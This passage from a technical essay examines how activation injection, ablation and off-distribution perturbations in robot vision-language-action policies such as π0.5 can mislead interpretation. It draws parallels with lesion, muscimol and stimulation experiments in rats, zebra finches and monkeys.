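The output is therefore the source action plus the difference in starting noise, and it does not depend on the scene in front of the robot.

In the earlier example, the right command was 0.8, the noise was −0.4 and the direction was 1.2. If the injected run starts from noise of 0.5, it ends at 1.7. Without injection, the expert would compute a direction of 0.3 from that starting point and reach 0.8, but full replacement removes this correction.

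Grant and colleagues give the same formula in their appendix on the physical arm and checked it in simulation. When they reused the source's noise, the injected action matched the source action exactly. With fresh noise, the error was 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, compared with a length of 1.03 for the action itself. On the arm, unmatched noise weakened the override and exaggerated the gripper commands, so they reused the source's noise there.

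The main simulated runs did not match the noise, so those robots received the source's commands with large random errors. These errors differ from one action to the next and partly cancel. Over n actions, a steady command moves the hand n times as far as one action would, while independent errors add up to only about √n times one error. This is probably why the override rate could still be close to 100%.

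### What playback predicts

A policy that always finds the requested object, wherever it is, would also repeat the source's commands if we overwrote its last layer in this way, so it would get a high override rate too. We therefore can't tell from π0.5's 99.6% override rate whether it tracks objects or has memorised their positions.

The random-vector control doesn't rule out playback. It shows that the content of the recording matters, but this would also be true under playback, since random activity produces random commands. Comparing versions of π0.5 trained on 168 to 1,693 demonstrations doesn't rule it out either. The versions gave identical results, and Grant and colleagues conclude that the number of demonstrations does not affect the override, but playback would give this result after any amount of training. They also predict that more diverse training data will make policies harder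 to override, but the derivation implies no such change for full replacement at the last layer.

The researchers meant the displaced-object test to be more direct. On the physical arm, they moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the original recording, 25 times in each direction between their two tasks. They reasoned that the arm might go to the recorded position, follow the object or move incoherently. In all 50 trials, it went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on nothing. When two blocks had changed places, it stacked them smoothly but with the colours wrong.

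With the noise matched, however, the policy issued the recorded commands, which could not depend on the object's current position. So we should expect a result of 50 out of 50 from almost any policy.

In the more informative trials, which had no injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position when given the source task's instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program. That conclusion is right, but it undercuts their broader claim that the policy's own motor programs are bound to absolute positions in the workspace.

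### What partial doses add

Playback is exact only when the injection replaces everything. In a separate experiment on π0.5, Grant and colleagues mixed live and recorded activity at both layers:

h = (1 − α) · h_live + α · h_source

They ran seven task pairs in simulation, with five rollouts of each pair at every dose α.

| Dose α | Source behaviour | Destination task completed | Cosine with source | Cosine with destination |
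|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 (0%) | 34 of 35 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 (11%) | 19 of 35 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 (97%) | 3 of 35 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 5 of 35 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 4 of 35 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Of the injection experiments, the one at half strength best supports their account. Activity from the current scene still reaches the readout, yet nearly every rollout resembles the source. They interpret this as a graded bias on the expert's trajectory, since a program that switched on only at full strength would have left these rollouts on the destination task.

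But averaging two motor commands could produce much the same series. The nominal dose understates the amount of source activity, because the blending happens twice. If the last layer passes on a mixture roughly in proportion, the live share falls to (1 − α)² and the source's share is

w = 1 − (1 − α)²

For doses of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, this gives w = 44%, 75% and 94%. The score records which of the two rollouts the commands resemble more. When two commands are equally strong, their average resembles the source more once w passes one half, so most rollouts should change category between doses of 0.25 and 0.5, and they did.

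Feedback makes the change steeper. Let x be the hand's position and g the position of the destination object. Suppose the live part of the command moves the hand towards g at K times the remaining distance, while the source part pushes it away at a steady rate u:

dx/dt = (1 − w) · K · (g − x) + w · u

If the push lasts long enough, the hand settles where the two parts cancel, at a distance from the object of

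w · u / ((1 − w) · K)

When u/K is 10 centimetres, the hand misses by about 8 centimetres if w is 44% and by 30 centimetres if w is 75%. At full replacement, nothing pulls the hand back. A moderate increase in dose can turn a small miss into a long movement in the source's direction.

The failures also look more like averaging than switching between two complete actions. At a dose of 0.25, at least 12 of the 35 rollouts failed the destination task without counting as source behaviour. A hand that follows the average of two paths can easily miss both objects. Similarity to the source drops above the half dose, which is odd for a stored program because it should presumably run most cleanly at full strength. The drop makes sense if live activity corrects some of the unmatched noise, since full replacement would remove that correction.

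This model is rough because it ignores the denoising steps, in which the live part keeps correcting towards the live action and so weakens the source's share. The data are also limited, because the five rollouts of each pair share one source recording, so the 35 rollouts are closer to seven independent cases. Even so, averaging explains the general shape of the results without assuming a program bound to coordinates, and the dose series doesn't favour either account.

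### When objects move and nobody injects anything

Better evidence for coordinate binding comes from policies that run undisturbed. LIBERO-PRO, a variant of the simulated benchmark LIBERO, which contains the task suites discussed so far, includes a test that changes the objects' positions. Grant and colleagues report that π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38% on this test, depending on the suite. In their own runs of one long task, π0.5 failed with all 25 random seeds in one consecutive series, but succeeded with 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring series. They attribute this to particular object layouts.

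A simple explanation is that each LIBERO task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout, as Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA*. A policy can therefore do well by learning a path, without learning to find the object. They randomized the positions of the objects and fixtures in the demonstrations and trained a much smaller policy, which also receives a list of the detected objects and their positions. This policy still succeeded in 86.5% of episodes when they moved the target 28 centimetres from its usual place.

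On LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects or changed tasks, it averaged 0.55, compared with 0.11 for π0.5. The gap is smaller in a fairer comparison. π0.5 scored 0.26 on changed tasks, instead of 0.01, in another evaluation that used the same instructions as Singh and Kanjilal.

These results are strong evidence that π0.5 depends on familiar layouts in LIBERO, but weaker evidence that it reaches for memorised coordinates, because success rates do not show where the gripper went. The policy might reach for the old position, or it might reach for the object and fail to grasp it. Measuring how far the gripper closes from the old and new positions would help distinguish these explanations.

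One observation on the physical arm does suggest that the policy memorised positions. After an injected recording ran out, the policy repeated fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions, which playback can't explain. But Grant and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the interrupted task left the policy in an unusual situation, where its behaviour may not be typical.

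The claim that motor programs are bound to coordinates is true in a narrow sense. Activity in the last layers specifies movements that take the arm to a particular place, but this would also be true of a policy that finds objects well, because a single readout converts that activity into commands. Whether π0.5 normally chooses its target by position seems to depend on its training. It probably relies largely on position in LIBERO, while the version trained for the physical arm could at least reach for a displaced object.

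Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that the coordinates might be relative to the scene instead of absolute. They suggest testing this by shifting the entire simulated world, but the test would be informative only if the intervention did not fully replace the computation.

### Interventions that leave the policy running

An intervention can reveal how a policy chooses only if the current scene can still affect the outcome. Moving the intervention to an earlier layer doesn't guarantee this. In a network with a single stream, overwriting every token position at layer 2 determines the output as completely as overwriting the last layer does. But in π0.5, after injecting activations at only the action positions in an early expert layer, the later layers can still attend to the live VLM pathway.

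Grant and colleagues ran the more informative kind of experiment on the VLM pathway. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added one direction to the activations at the instruction tokens in layer 2. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 139 for the true instruction. The rest of the network still processed the current images, so this can't be playback. The result is much better evidence about selection than the override rate, although no other instruction was competing with the edit. Repeating the experiment with the target object moved would show whether the edit supplies a goal or only a familiar place to reach.

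Researchers can also narrow the intervention. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* examines what the attention step of a single layer adds to the stream in π0.5's action expert, and leaves the contributions of earlier layers alone. This helps locate where a changed instruction first affects the computation. However, the paper estimates the change in training loss without running the robot, so its results can't show which object the arm would reach for.

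*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* changes only what the VLM pathway passes to chosen layers of the expert, at the first timestep and with the starting noise held fixed. In π0.5, patching this input at one layer moved the predicted path up to about 35% of the way towards the other object, and patching it at three neighbouring layers moved the path more than 70% of the way.

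Swapping the objects' positions can show whether copied activity encodes the target object or its location. Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction names the apple. In the donor episode, the fruits have changed places and the instruction names the banana, so both episodes call for a reach to the left. The arm should now go right if the copied activity encodes "banana", but still go left if it encodes "left". Full replacement at the last layer would send the arm left in either case.

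With such pairs, the study found that activity at the object's name in early to middle layers determines which object the policy selects, while later text positions carry the object's location. The researchers also tested the connection between the two parts during whole tasks by letting the expert attend to the VLM pathway at only three layers. With this restriction, the physical robot succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the original policy.

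Weaker doses can leave the natural computation running in a brain as well. Griffin and colleagues chose their sites using pulses of 15 microamps, delivered 15 times a second, and averaged the muscle response over at least 500 pulses. The pulses produced small changes on top of the monkey's own muscle activity. A comparable experiment on a policy would use small doses at one layer, match the noise, and count complete reaches for each object in a scene that contains both.

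A researcher can also replace v at only the first of the ten denoising steps. The source then contributes a tenth of its full push, and the expert computes the other nine steps from the live scene. If the scene and instruction allow only one sensible action, those nine steps should largely undo the push. If a cup and a plate are equally good targets, the same push might determine which one the arm picks up. An effect that appears only when both actions are possible would be evidence about selection, because playing back a recording could not produce it.

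## Effects on circuits downstream of the target

Ablation can't cause the playback of recorded actions that makes activation injection hard to interpret, but it removes an input that later components normally receive. If the robot then fails, those later components may have stopped working properly, and the ablated one may have had little to do with the action. Neuroscientists call a change in behaviour an off-target effect when it comes from disturbing circuits other than the one they manipulated. Some of the best evidence comes from rats and songbirds, in which destroying a region can do less lasting harm than briefly silencing it would suggest.

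### Skills that survive a lesion but not a drug

In 2015 Risa Kawai, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues reported that rats can keep a learned skill without motor cortex. The rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then destroyed motor cortex, and the skill was intact when they tested the rats 5 to 10 days later.

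Later that year, in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) described what happened when the same laboratory silenced motor cortex instead. They injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. They estimated that the drug directly affected a far smaller volume than the lesions had. They began testing an hour and a half after the injection and stopped after 10 minutes, to give the rats little chance to adapt. The rats timed far fewer pairs of presses correctly, and their paw movements lost their usual shape. In one rat that had both treatments, a low dose of muscimol disrupted its presses, but it performed normally when tested 10 days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex.

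In five other rats, the researchers made neurons in motor cortex sensitive to light and switched a light on at the first press, for either 50 milliseconds or a second. This stimulation also disrupted the timing and paw movements of the skill, though the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

Otchy and colleagues proposed that a sudden change in motor cortex disturbs downstream circuits, which can produce the skill by themselves once they have adjusted. Most researchers would have concluded from the drug and light experiments alone that motor cortex produces the skill. Nobody had identified the downstream circuits in the rat, so Otchy and colleagues tested their proposal in zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better known.

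A male zebra finch sings one learned song, made of a few syllables in a fixed order. A brain region called HVC is essential for the song and receives excitation from a smaller region called Nif. Researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. The birds began singing again two days later, and their songs had changed little. In five other birds, the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were variable and unstructured, like the babbling of a young bird or the song of an adult without HVC. Leakage of the drug into HVC does not explain the effect, because the same dose injected 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, and closer to HVC, did not affect the song.

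To see what happened in HVC, the researchers recorded from it while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four of eleven birds, and the main results come from those four. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped at once and then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. If the recovery is exponential, the share of the loss that remains after t hours is

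e^(−t/3.4)

This leaves 91% of the effect after 20 minutes, 37% after 3.4 hours and less than 0.1% after a day. A bird that sings 20 minutes after an injection does so when its HVC has barely begun to recover. Birds usually don't sing for a day or two after surgery, so earlier lesion studies missed the deficit. The pattern of HVC activity during song took longer to recover than the spontaneous activity, but the song was back to normal by the second day. Across all the birds, HVC's activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif, which suggests that the loss of Nif caused the change, not the current itself.

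### How a deprived circuit can recover

Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each exciting the next. Nif adds some excitation to every group. Suppose a group needs 10 units of input to fire and receives 9 from the previous group and 3 from Nif. The 2 spare units let it fire despite ordinary fluctuations. Without Nif, it is 1 unit short and fires only when a fluctuation makes up the difference.

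Small failures add up along a chain. If each of 50 links works 99.9% of the time, the chain reaches its end in 95% of songs, but at 98% per link it does so in only 36%. Weaker input also makes neurons reach threshold later, which slows the sequence. The model therefore predicts that birds without Nif will sing more slowly and break off early more often. The lesioned birds did both, and both problems faded over the following days.

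The recovery in the model comes from homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to return to their usual level of activity. A neuron that fires too little gradually becomes easier to excite. In the example, lowering the threshold from 10 units to 7 restores the 2 spare units without any input from Nif. Adjusting the neurons' electrical resistance or the strength of their connections instead gave similar results. None of these changes requires information about the song, because the chain already contains the order of the syllables and only needs enough excitation to run. This makes Nif's role in singing permissive. The recordings fit this account but don't rule out other mechanisms.

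Newer experiments support the idea that HVC contains the sequence. Massimo Trusel, Todd Roberts and colleagues made HVC neurons sensitive to light in a *Nature* study described in UT Southwestern's *Birds’ songs may help unlock brain patterns behind speech* (2026). A flash lasting a few milliseconds made a singing bird stop and quickly start again from the first syllable. The study's preprint, *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), reports that this happened at any point in the song. The researchers also manipulated HVC's main inputs and found that a bird needed input from the thalamus to start a song, but could finish a song already under way without any of the inputs they tested.

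If those inputs included Nif, this is hard to reconcile with the shapeless songs under muscimol, unless the two methods disturbed HVC to different degrees. A one-way chain also doesn't explain why a flash in the middle of a song should make the song restart. Trusel and colleagues reproduced the restart with a richer model of the connections within HVC.

### Whether the recovery is compensation

Neuroscientists usually give a different explanation for the mild effects of lesions, which is that after an injury an animal can learn a new strategy or another circuit can take over the lost function. Muscimol acts within minutes, leaving no time for this compensation, so on this view its effects show the region's true role more clearly than a lesion's do. Compensation is a reasonable explanation for the results of Jeurissen and colleagues, whose monkeys recovered from silencing of area LIP while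 they worked through hundreds of trials.

Otchy and colleagues chose their two skills to test this explanation. An injured animal practises looking around and reaching in everyday life, but a rat can't practise a timed lever press without the lever. The finches that lost Nif on both sides did not sing for two days, and their first songs after that were already normal. The animals also recovered the same movements they had used before the injury. Many different paw movements would produce two presses 700 milliseconds apart, so a rat that had relearned the task from scratch would probably have used new ones.

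This is strong evidence against the claim that practice built a replacement. It is weaker for the four birds whose HVC was recorded, because they resumed singing after about 1.3 hours and so got some practice. However, the timing of their HVC activity improved mostly overnight, when they were not singing. Homeostasis is also a kind of compensation, since it alters the circuit. The lesions therefore show only that HVC can produce the song without Nif once the circuit has adjusted. The muscimol experiment shows that HVC in an intact bird needs Nif's excitation.

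Other tasks may depend on motor cortex more directly. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) reports that silencing cortex with light stopped animals from starting or completing a learned reach for a food pellet. The paper suggests that the lever task requires only a time interval, while the reach requires a precise position in space. It notes that one unusual rat in Kawai's study did make precise movements to the lever and got worse after its lesion. One rat is weak evidence, and sudden silencing could disturb downstream circuits in the reaching task as well. Testing the same reach after a lesion, without practice in between, would better show whether it depends directly on cortex.

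Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, studied two pathways that could be involved in a task like the lever press. Silencing the neurons that run from motor cortex to the striatum prevented rats from learning the skill but had no effect once they had learned it. Silencing the neurons that run from the thalamus to the striatum disrupted the learned skill, and the rats could not relearn it. This persistent deficit is better evidence that a pathway matters for execution than a deficit during one short session would be. The results also suggest that muscimol in motor cortex impairs performance through a route other than the striatum, perhaps the brainstem, unless the striatum had time to adjust in the later experiment.

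### What to put in place of a missing component

A trained policy has no homeostasis, so when a researcher ablates a layer, later layers process the altered input the same way on the thousandth call as on the first. Other components may compensate for some of the loss within a single pass, but no thresholds adjust over the following hours. Even a permanent ablation is therefore more like the first minutes after a muscimol injection than like a healed lesion. In π0.5, each layer of the action expert also runs at all ten denoising steps, so ablating one disturbs the computation ten times per chunk of actions.

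But a researcher can choose what the later layers receive in place of the component's output: zeros (zero ablation), its average over many episodes (mean ablation), or its value from another, randomly chosen episode (resample ablation).

A toy policy shows how these can lead to different conclusions. Suppose it adds two numbers, subtracts 10, and reaches for the cup if the result is positive and for the plate if it is negative. The component under study supplies one number, which is 11 when the instruction names the cup and 9 when it names the plate. The rest of the network supplies the other, which is 2 or −2.

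| Treatment of the component | Result when the instruction names the cup | Result when the instruction names the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 + 11 − 10 = 3, cup | −2 + 9 − 10 = −3, plate |
| Zero ablation | 2 + 0 − 10 = −8, plate | −2 + 0 − 10 = −12, plate |
| Mean ablation | 2 + 10 − 10 = 2, cup | −2 + 10 − 10 = −2, plate |
| Resample ablation, from the other instruction | 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, cup | −2 + 11 − 10 = −1, plate |

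Mean ablation shows that the policy can choose correctly without the component's information, as long as the rest of the network receives the constant 10 it depends on. This constant is like Nif's excitation of HVC. Zero ablation removes the constant too, and the robot then always reaches for the plate. This result alone doesn't show that the component selects the cup. Resample ablation supplies false information, but the robot still chooses correctly because the rest of the network outweighs it.

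Mean ablation comes closest of the three to removing the information while leaving the drive, but how close depends on what one averages over. Grant and colleagues did not compare these ablations, but another of their experiments shows how much the choice of average can matter. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a limited set of features, and ran the policies on the rebuilt activity. When they rebuilt each position in the action expert of π0.5 separately, the robot succeeded in 81.3% of trials. When they averaged over the action positions first, it succeeded in 3.3%. In X-VLA, the averaged version did better, with 80.4% against 50.6%. π0.5 apparently needs the differences between one action in a chunk and the next, so a mean ablation in that policy should average each position separately over episodes.

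### What happens when a whole layer goes to zero

Grant and colleagues also set single layers to zero. The table gives the success rates. The figures for SmolVLA are averages over the layers of its action expert.

| Task suite | X-VLA, intact | X-VLA, any one layer zeroed | SmolVLA, intact | SmolVLA, one expert layer zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten goals in one scene | 98.8% | 0% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
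| Varied objects | 98.8% | 0% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Spatial tasks | 95.6% | 0% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Long and mixed tasks | 87.6% | 0% | 41.2% | 19.2% |

The two columns of results, in which every layer of X-VLA appears essential and most layers of SmolVLA's expert do not, come from different interventions. In X-VLA, Grant and colleagues zeroed the whole residual stream after a layer. In SmolVLA, as with injection, they could intervene only on the feed-forward network's contribution. They point this out and describe the X-VLA figures as upper bounds on a layer's importance.

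X-VLA passes its information about the scene through a single stack of layers, so after one layer is zeroed, the remaining layers can't respond to the objects' positions or the instruction. The robot will fail whichever layer the researcher chooses, so its failure is weak evidence about what that layer does.

GR00T N1.5 also fell to 0% on the suites tested, for any of the 16 layers that generate its actions. Here the later layers can often still read the scene, because they attend to the vision-language part of the model. But zeroing the stream hides the half-finished actions from them. In flow matching, the network learns to output A − ε, the demonstrated actions minus the starting noise. If it can't see the mixture of the two, the best it can do is to output the average of A − ε for the scene. The noise averages to zero, which leaves the average demonstrated action, Ā. After all the denoising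 steps, the policy's output is then

ε + Ā

All of the starting noise remains, so the arm would jerk randomly even if the later layers encoded the correct action. We should expect the 0% result from this off-target effect alone.

A fairer test would skip a layer, so that the stream passes through unchanged and loses only what that layer would have added. Sun, Feng and colleagues did this in *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), using OpenVLA-OFT on the suite with ten goals in one scene. The intact policy succeeded in 98% of trials. Skipping 4 of its 32 layers lowered this to 78%, and skipping 8 lowered it to 18%. The same type of policy almost never succeeded when Grant and colleagues zeroed the stream at any one of five layers. They used an empty instruction, which by itself reduces success on this suite to 12%, so the comparison is rough. Still, there is little reason to think that one layer matters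 more than four, since zeroing the stream at one layer destroys more than skipping four layers does.

### Removal followed by retraining

A policy can't recover from an ablation by itself, but researchers can retrain it, and it then often performs much better than it would without retraining. Sun and colleagues removed 16 of OpenVLA-OFT's 32 layers, fine-tuned the rest, and got 100% success on a suite where skipping 8 layers without retraining had reduced success to 18%. With only 2 layers left, fine-tuning still brought success to 90%. The researchers distinguish a layer's importance, which is how much performance drops immediately when it is removed, from its recoverability, which is how well the policy performs after retraining.

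Sun and colleagues removed the layers before fine-tuning the policy on these tasks, so the smaller policy learned the skill without them. This makes it different from a rat that regains a lost skill as its lesion heals. The difference matters a great deal in rats, because Kawai and colleagues found that they need motor cortex to learn the lever task but not to perform it. The layers are not needed for learning these tasks, but a full-sized policy might still use them.

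The recovery was also less complete than the standard tasks suggested. When Sun and colleagues removed half of the language layers from π0.5, its success on those tasks did not fall, but its average success on a version of the benchmark that changes the scene and the instructions fell from 81.4% to 77.6%. The largest loss, from 60.3% to 49.7%, was on trials where the arm started in an unusual position. This was more than twice the loss on trials with reworded instructions, so these layers evidently do more than process language.

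*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, from October 2026, gives the most striking example of removal. In the policy MolmoBot, the action expert receives information from all 36 layers of the VLM pathway. The researchers trained a new policy from a vision-language model, with connections from only three of those layers. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the released policy. They also cut down the released policy and trained it further, which is closer to a lesion.

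| Layers that supply the action expert | Training after the restriction | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 (released policy) | None | 46.9% |
| 23 to 25 | 250,000 steps, from a vision-language model | 46.7% |
| 24 | 250,000 steps, from a vision-language model | 45.6% |
| 23 to 25 | 50,000 steps, from the released policy | 45.1% |
| 24 | 50,000 steps, from the released policy | 44.5% |
| 12 | 50,000 steps, from the released policy | 17.8% |

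The last row is a valuable control because, if 50,000 steps of training could build a good policy from any connection, layer 12 should have done as well as layer 24. Instead, retraining worked much better with the layers that patching had picked out. But an expert that reads only layer 12 also misses everything the later layers compute, and the study reports no result for a layer-12 policy trained from the beginning. The control therefore shows that layer 12 is a poor place to read from after brief retraining, but it doesn't rule out that a policy could learn to use it.

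When the researchers patched all but the strongest connections in the released policy, the arm's predicted path still shifted noticeably. The other connections therefore influence that policy, even though the new policy learned to work without them, so the table doesn't show that the released policy relies on three layers alone.

Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, describes retraining that appeared to work on recorded data but failed in simulation. Jia removed 4 of the 12 layers of Octo-Base, a general-purpose robot policy, and trained the remaining 8 for 300,000 steps to imitate the original's internal activity and to predict recorded actions. On recorded data, the smaller policy matched the original almost exactly. In a simulator, the original put an eggplant in a basket in 40 of 72 trials and the smaller policy in none. The smaller policy could often do the early parts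 of the task. In one set of 24 trials, it moved the eggplant in 18 and grasped it in 11, but never got the eggplant to the basket.

The eight remaining layers were enough for carrying objects, but the earlier training had failed to teach them the task. Further training on the same data didn't help, and neither did adding other recordings from a similar setting. Jia then replaced half of the training data with 324 successful rollouts that the original policy had performed in the simulator. After 8,000 steps, the smaller policy succeeded in 18 of 36 trials on layouts that did not appear in those rollouts, compared with 17 for the original. An otherwise identical run without the new data never succeeded in more than 1 of 36 trials. Jia can't say whether the rollouts helped because they were successful, because they came from the original policy or because they showed the simulator.

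### When the comparison is informative

Comparing a sudden ablation with removal and retraining can show that a task doesn't require a particular component, but it is much harder to learn from this comparison what the component did before its removal. The rats and finches recovered their old behaviour in its original form without practice. Retraining, however, gives a policy practice, usually a lot of it, and a success rate doesn't show whether the policy does the task the same way as before.

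π0.5 provides a hint that it may not. In the October study, the version fine-tuned with connections from only three layers succeeded about as often on a physical arm as the unrestricted one, but it finished its successful trials in 26.5 seconds on average, compared with 34.9. The restriction hardly changed how fast the network ran, so the arm must have been moving differently. The restricted policy seems to have learned its own version of the tasks.

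If the movements matched instead, that would be weaker evidence in policies than it is in rats. Each rat had developed its own sequence, and nothing in the task required it to return to that sequence. Two policies trained on the same demonstrations may move alike because the demonstrations determine their movements. Researchers could instead compare choices that the demonstrations don't determine, such as which of two identical cups a policy picks up. They would first need to check that these choices differ between full-sized policies from separate training runs.

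A better counterpart of homeostasis would restrict what can change after the ablation. A researcher could leave all the connections alone and adjust only a constant, b, that is added to the input of each unit in the later layers. Let m be the unit's average activity before the ablation and a its average now. Assuming that a larger input raises the unit's activity, the rule is

b ← b + η(m − a)

with η a small positive number. The constant rises if the unit is less active than it used to be and falls if it is more active. The policy can run on ordinary scenes while this happens, and it gets no demonstrations and no signal of success. If it then performs the task again, the ablated component was probably supplying drive, as Nif does. If it recovers only after training on demonstrations, the retraining may have built a new solution. None of the studies above tried this.

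One could study how the policy selects an object by running such tests in a scene with both a cup and a plate, and recording which object the arm reaches for as well as whether it succeeds. Suppose zeroing a component stops the arm from working, but mean ablation restores skilled reaches. If the arm again reaches for the object named in the instruction, the choice did not depend on the component's information. If it reaches just as skilfully but no longer favours the named object, the choice did depend on that information, and zero ablation had hidden this by disabling the arm.

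## Activity states the system does not produce by itself

Replacing a component's output with its average gives later components a familiar level of input, but the average may be a pattern that never occurs in any episode. Stimulation, added directions and injection can also put a system into an off-distribution state, a pattern of activity it does not produce in normal operation. Neuroscientists call such brain states non-physiological.

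An off-distribution state can mislead researchers in two ways. It may engage mechanisms that are idle in normal use and produce the expected behaviour through them. It may also miss the mechanisms that matter, so a large disturbance has no effect and the researcher wrongly concludes that the site plays no part in the behaviour.

In 2017 Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz described this geometrically. Each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate, so the activity of 200 neurons is a point in a 200-dimensional space. Connections and shared inputs keep the population within a small part of that space. For example, if two neurons always fire at equal rates, their activity stays on a line. A perturbation that moves them from (10, 10) to (20, 20) stays within the natural range, so its effect on behaviour is evidence about what that natural variation does. If the perturbation instead moves them to (20,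 5), which is outside the range, its effect shows how the rest of the brain responds to a pattern it would not otherwise receive, and this is harder to relate to normal function.

### A large push that left reaching unchanged

To apply this idea, researchers have to record a population of neurons while they perturb it. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues did this in the motor cortex of monkeys in a 2022 preprint, *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*. They compared three hypotheses about the rule that takes the population from one state to the next during a reach.

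| Hypothesis | How activity evolves | What should follow a push |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | The circuit can sustain patterns in many dimensions, and a simple task uses only a few of them | Complex changes that long outlast the push, in almost any direction |
| Subspace-structured | Activity in a small set of dimensions determines how the task-related activity unfolds | Lasting changes if the push reaches those dimensions, rapid decay otherwise |
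| Path-following | Inputs from other areas hold the population to a set path | Rapid decay in every direction |

In two monkeys, researchers made excitatory neurons in primary motor cortex and dorsal premotor cortex sensitive to light. The monkeys performed a delayed-response task with four reach targets. On randomly chosen trials, a continuous 200-millisecond light pulse arrived before the trial, during the delay, around the go signal or as the hand started to move. The researchers recorded between 205 and 246 neurons around each of four stimulation sites.

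The light displaced the population's activity by more than the greatest distance between any two states it passed through on ordinary trials, yet the reaches followed their usual paths at their usual speeds. The only effect on behaviour was a modest delay in starting the reach when the light reached premotor cortex at the go signal. Once the light went off, the displacement decayed rapidly.

The rapid decay counts against the reservoir hypothesis, since a representative reservoir model responded to random pushes with long-lasting changes. But it was also puzzling, because much of the push lay in the dimensions where activity varies most during reaching, more than expected for a random direction, and activity in those dimensions normally changes slowly. A simple linear model that O'Shea and colleagues fitted to the ordinary trials also predicted that the push would fade slowly.

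### How a push can overlap with a slow direction and still vanish

Two dimensions are enough to show what the simple model gets wrong. Suppose a disturbance along the direction s = (1, 0) keeps 95% of its size at each time step, while a disturbance along f = (0.8, 0.6) keeps only 30%. Any push can be written as a·s + b·f, and after n steps it has become

a · 0.95ⁿ · s + b · 0.3ⁿ · f

A push of length 1 along f has a = 0 and b = 1, so after five steps its length is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. It decays this quickly even though it overlaps strongly with the slow direction, with a cosine of 0.8.

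| Push | Overlap with the slow direction | What remains after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.77, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.002, 0.001) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (−1.03, 0.002) |

The last row shows the opposite error. The push (0, 1) has a slow part, even though it is at right angles to the slow direction and so has no overlap with it. The push equals −1.33·s + 1.67·f, and the two parts cancel along the first coordinate. As the fast part dies away, the slow part remains, and after five steps it is slightly larger than the original push. Overlap reliably measures the slow part only when the slow and fast directions are perpendicular. A system in which they are not is called non-normal.

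Cortex could have this structure because excitatory and inhibitory neurons are tightly coupled. O'Shea and colleagues built a network of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units and fitted it only to trials without light. They confined the slow, task-related dynamics to a subspace with one dimension for every 100 units, so a random push of length 1 has an expected length of √(1/100), or 0.1, within that subspace. In the model, stimulating the excitatory units raises the activity of both types of unit together, and inhibition then quickly cancels the rise. Ordinary inputs also produce this joint rise, so it accounts for much of the variation in activity during reaching, even though it has little effect on later activity.

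The network reproduced the large push and its rapid decay, although the researchers had not fitted it to any trials with light. This is good evidence that the mechanism could work, but weaker evidence that motor cortex uses it, because another circuit might behave the same way. The practical lesson, which depends less on the model, is that the directions in which a population's activity varies most, which researchers often treat as the important ones, may have little influence on what happens next. World Wide's *Relating circuit dynamics to computation*, a seminar abstract on preparatory activity, similarly argues that a small change along one dimension can matter more than a large change along another.

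The recordings suggest that the light did not change activity along the dimensions involved in controlling a reach. Without the recordings, a researcher might have concluded from the unchanged reaches that motor cortex has no role in controlling them.

### Electric current that draws different reaches together

The rapid decay after the light pulse was compatible with both remaining hypotheses. To choose between them, O'Shea and colleagues needed a perturbation that reached the dimensions controlling the movement. They used ICMS, which can readily move a limb, and trained two more monkeys on the same task. They delivered 333 pulses per second at 20 to 160 microamps, usually for 200 milliseconds, and developed a way to separate the neurons' activity from the electrical interference.

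Like the light, the current shifted the population by a large amount that was the same for every reach. In many of the 21 sessions, however, it also moved the states for different reaches closer together. The researchers measured this with a contraction factor:

c = variance between conditions with stimulation / variance between conditions without it

Suppose three reaches normally correspond to activity of −10, 0 and 10 along some dimension. If stimulation changes these values to 40, 50 and 60, the shift is large but the differences between reaches are unchanged, so the contraction factor c is 1. If it changes them to 45, 50 and 55, the average shift is the same but the differences are halved, so c is 0.25. Light left c near 1.

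In the 11 primary motor cortex sessions that used current during the movement, the hand's velocity changed more when the states had contracted more, and contraction accounted for about 63% of the variation between sessions (R² = 0.632). The size of the overall shift did not predict the change in velocity. In premotor cortex, the relationship with contraction was weaker and not statistically significant.

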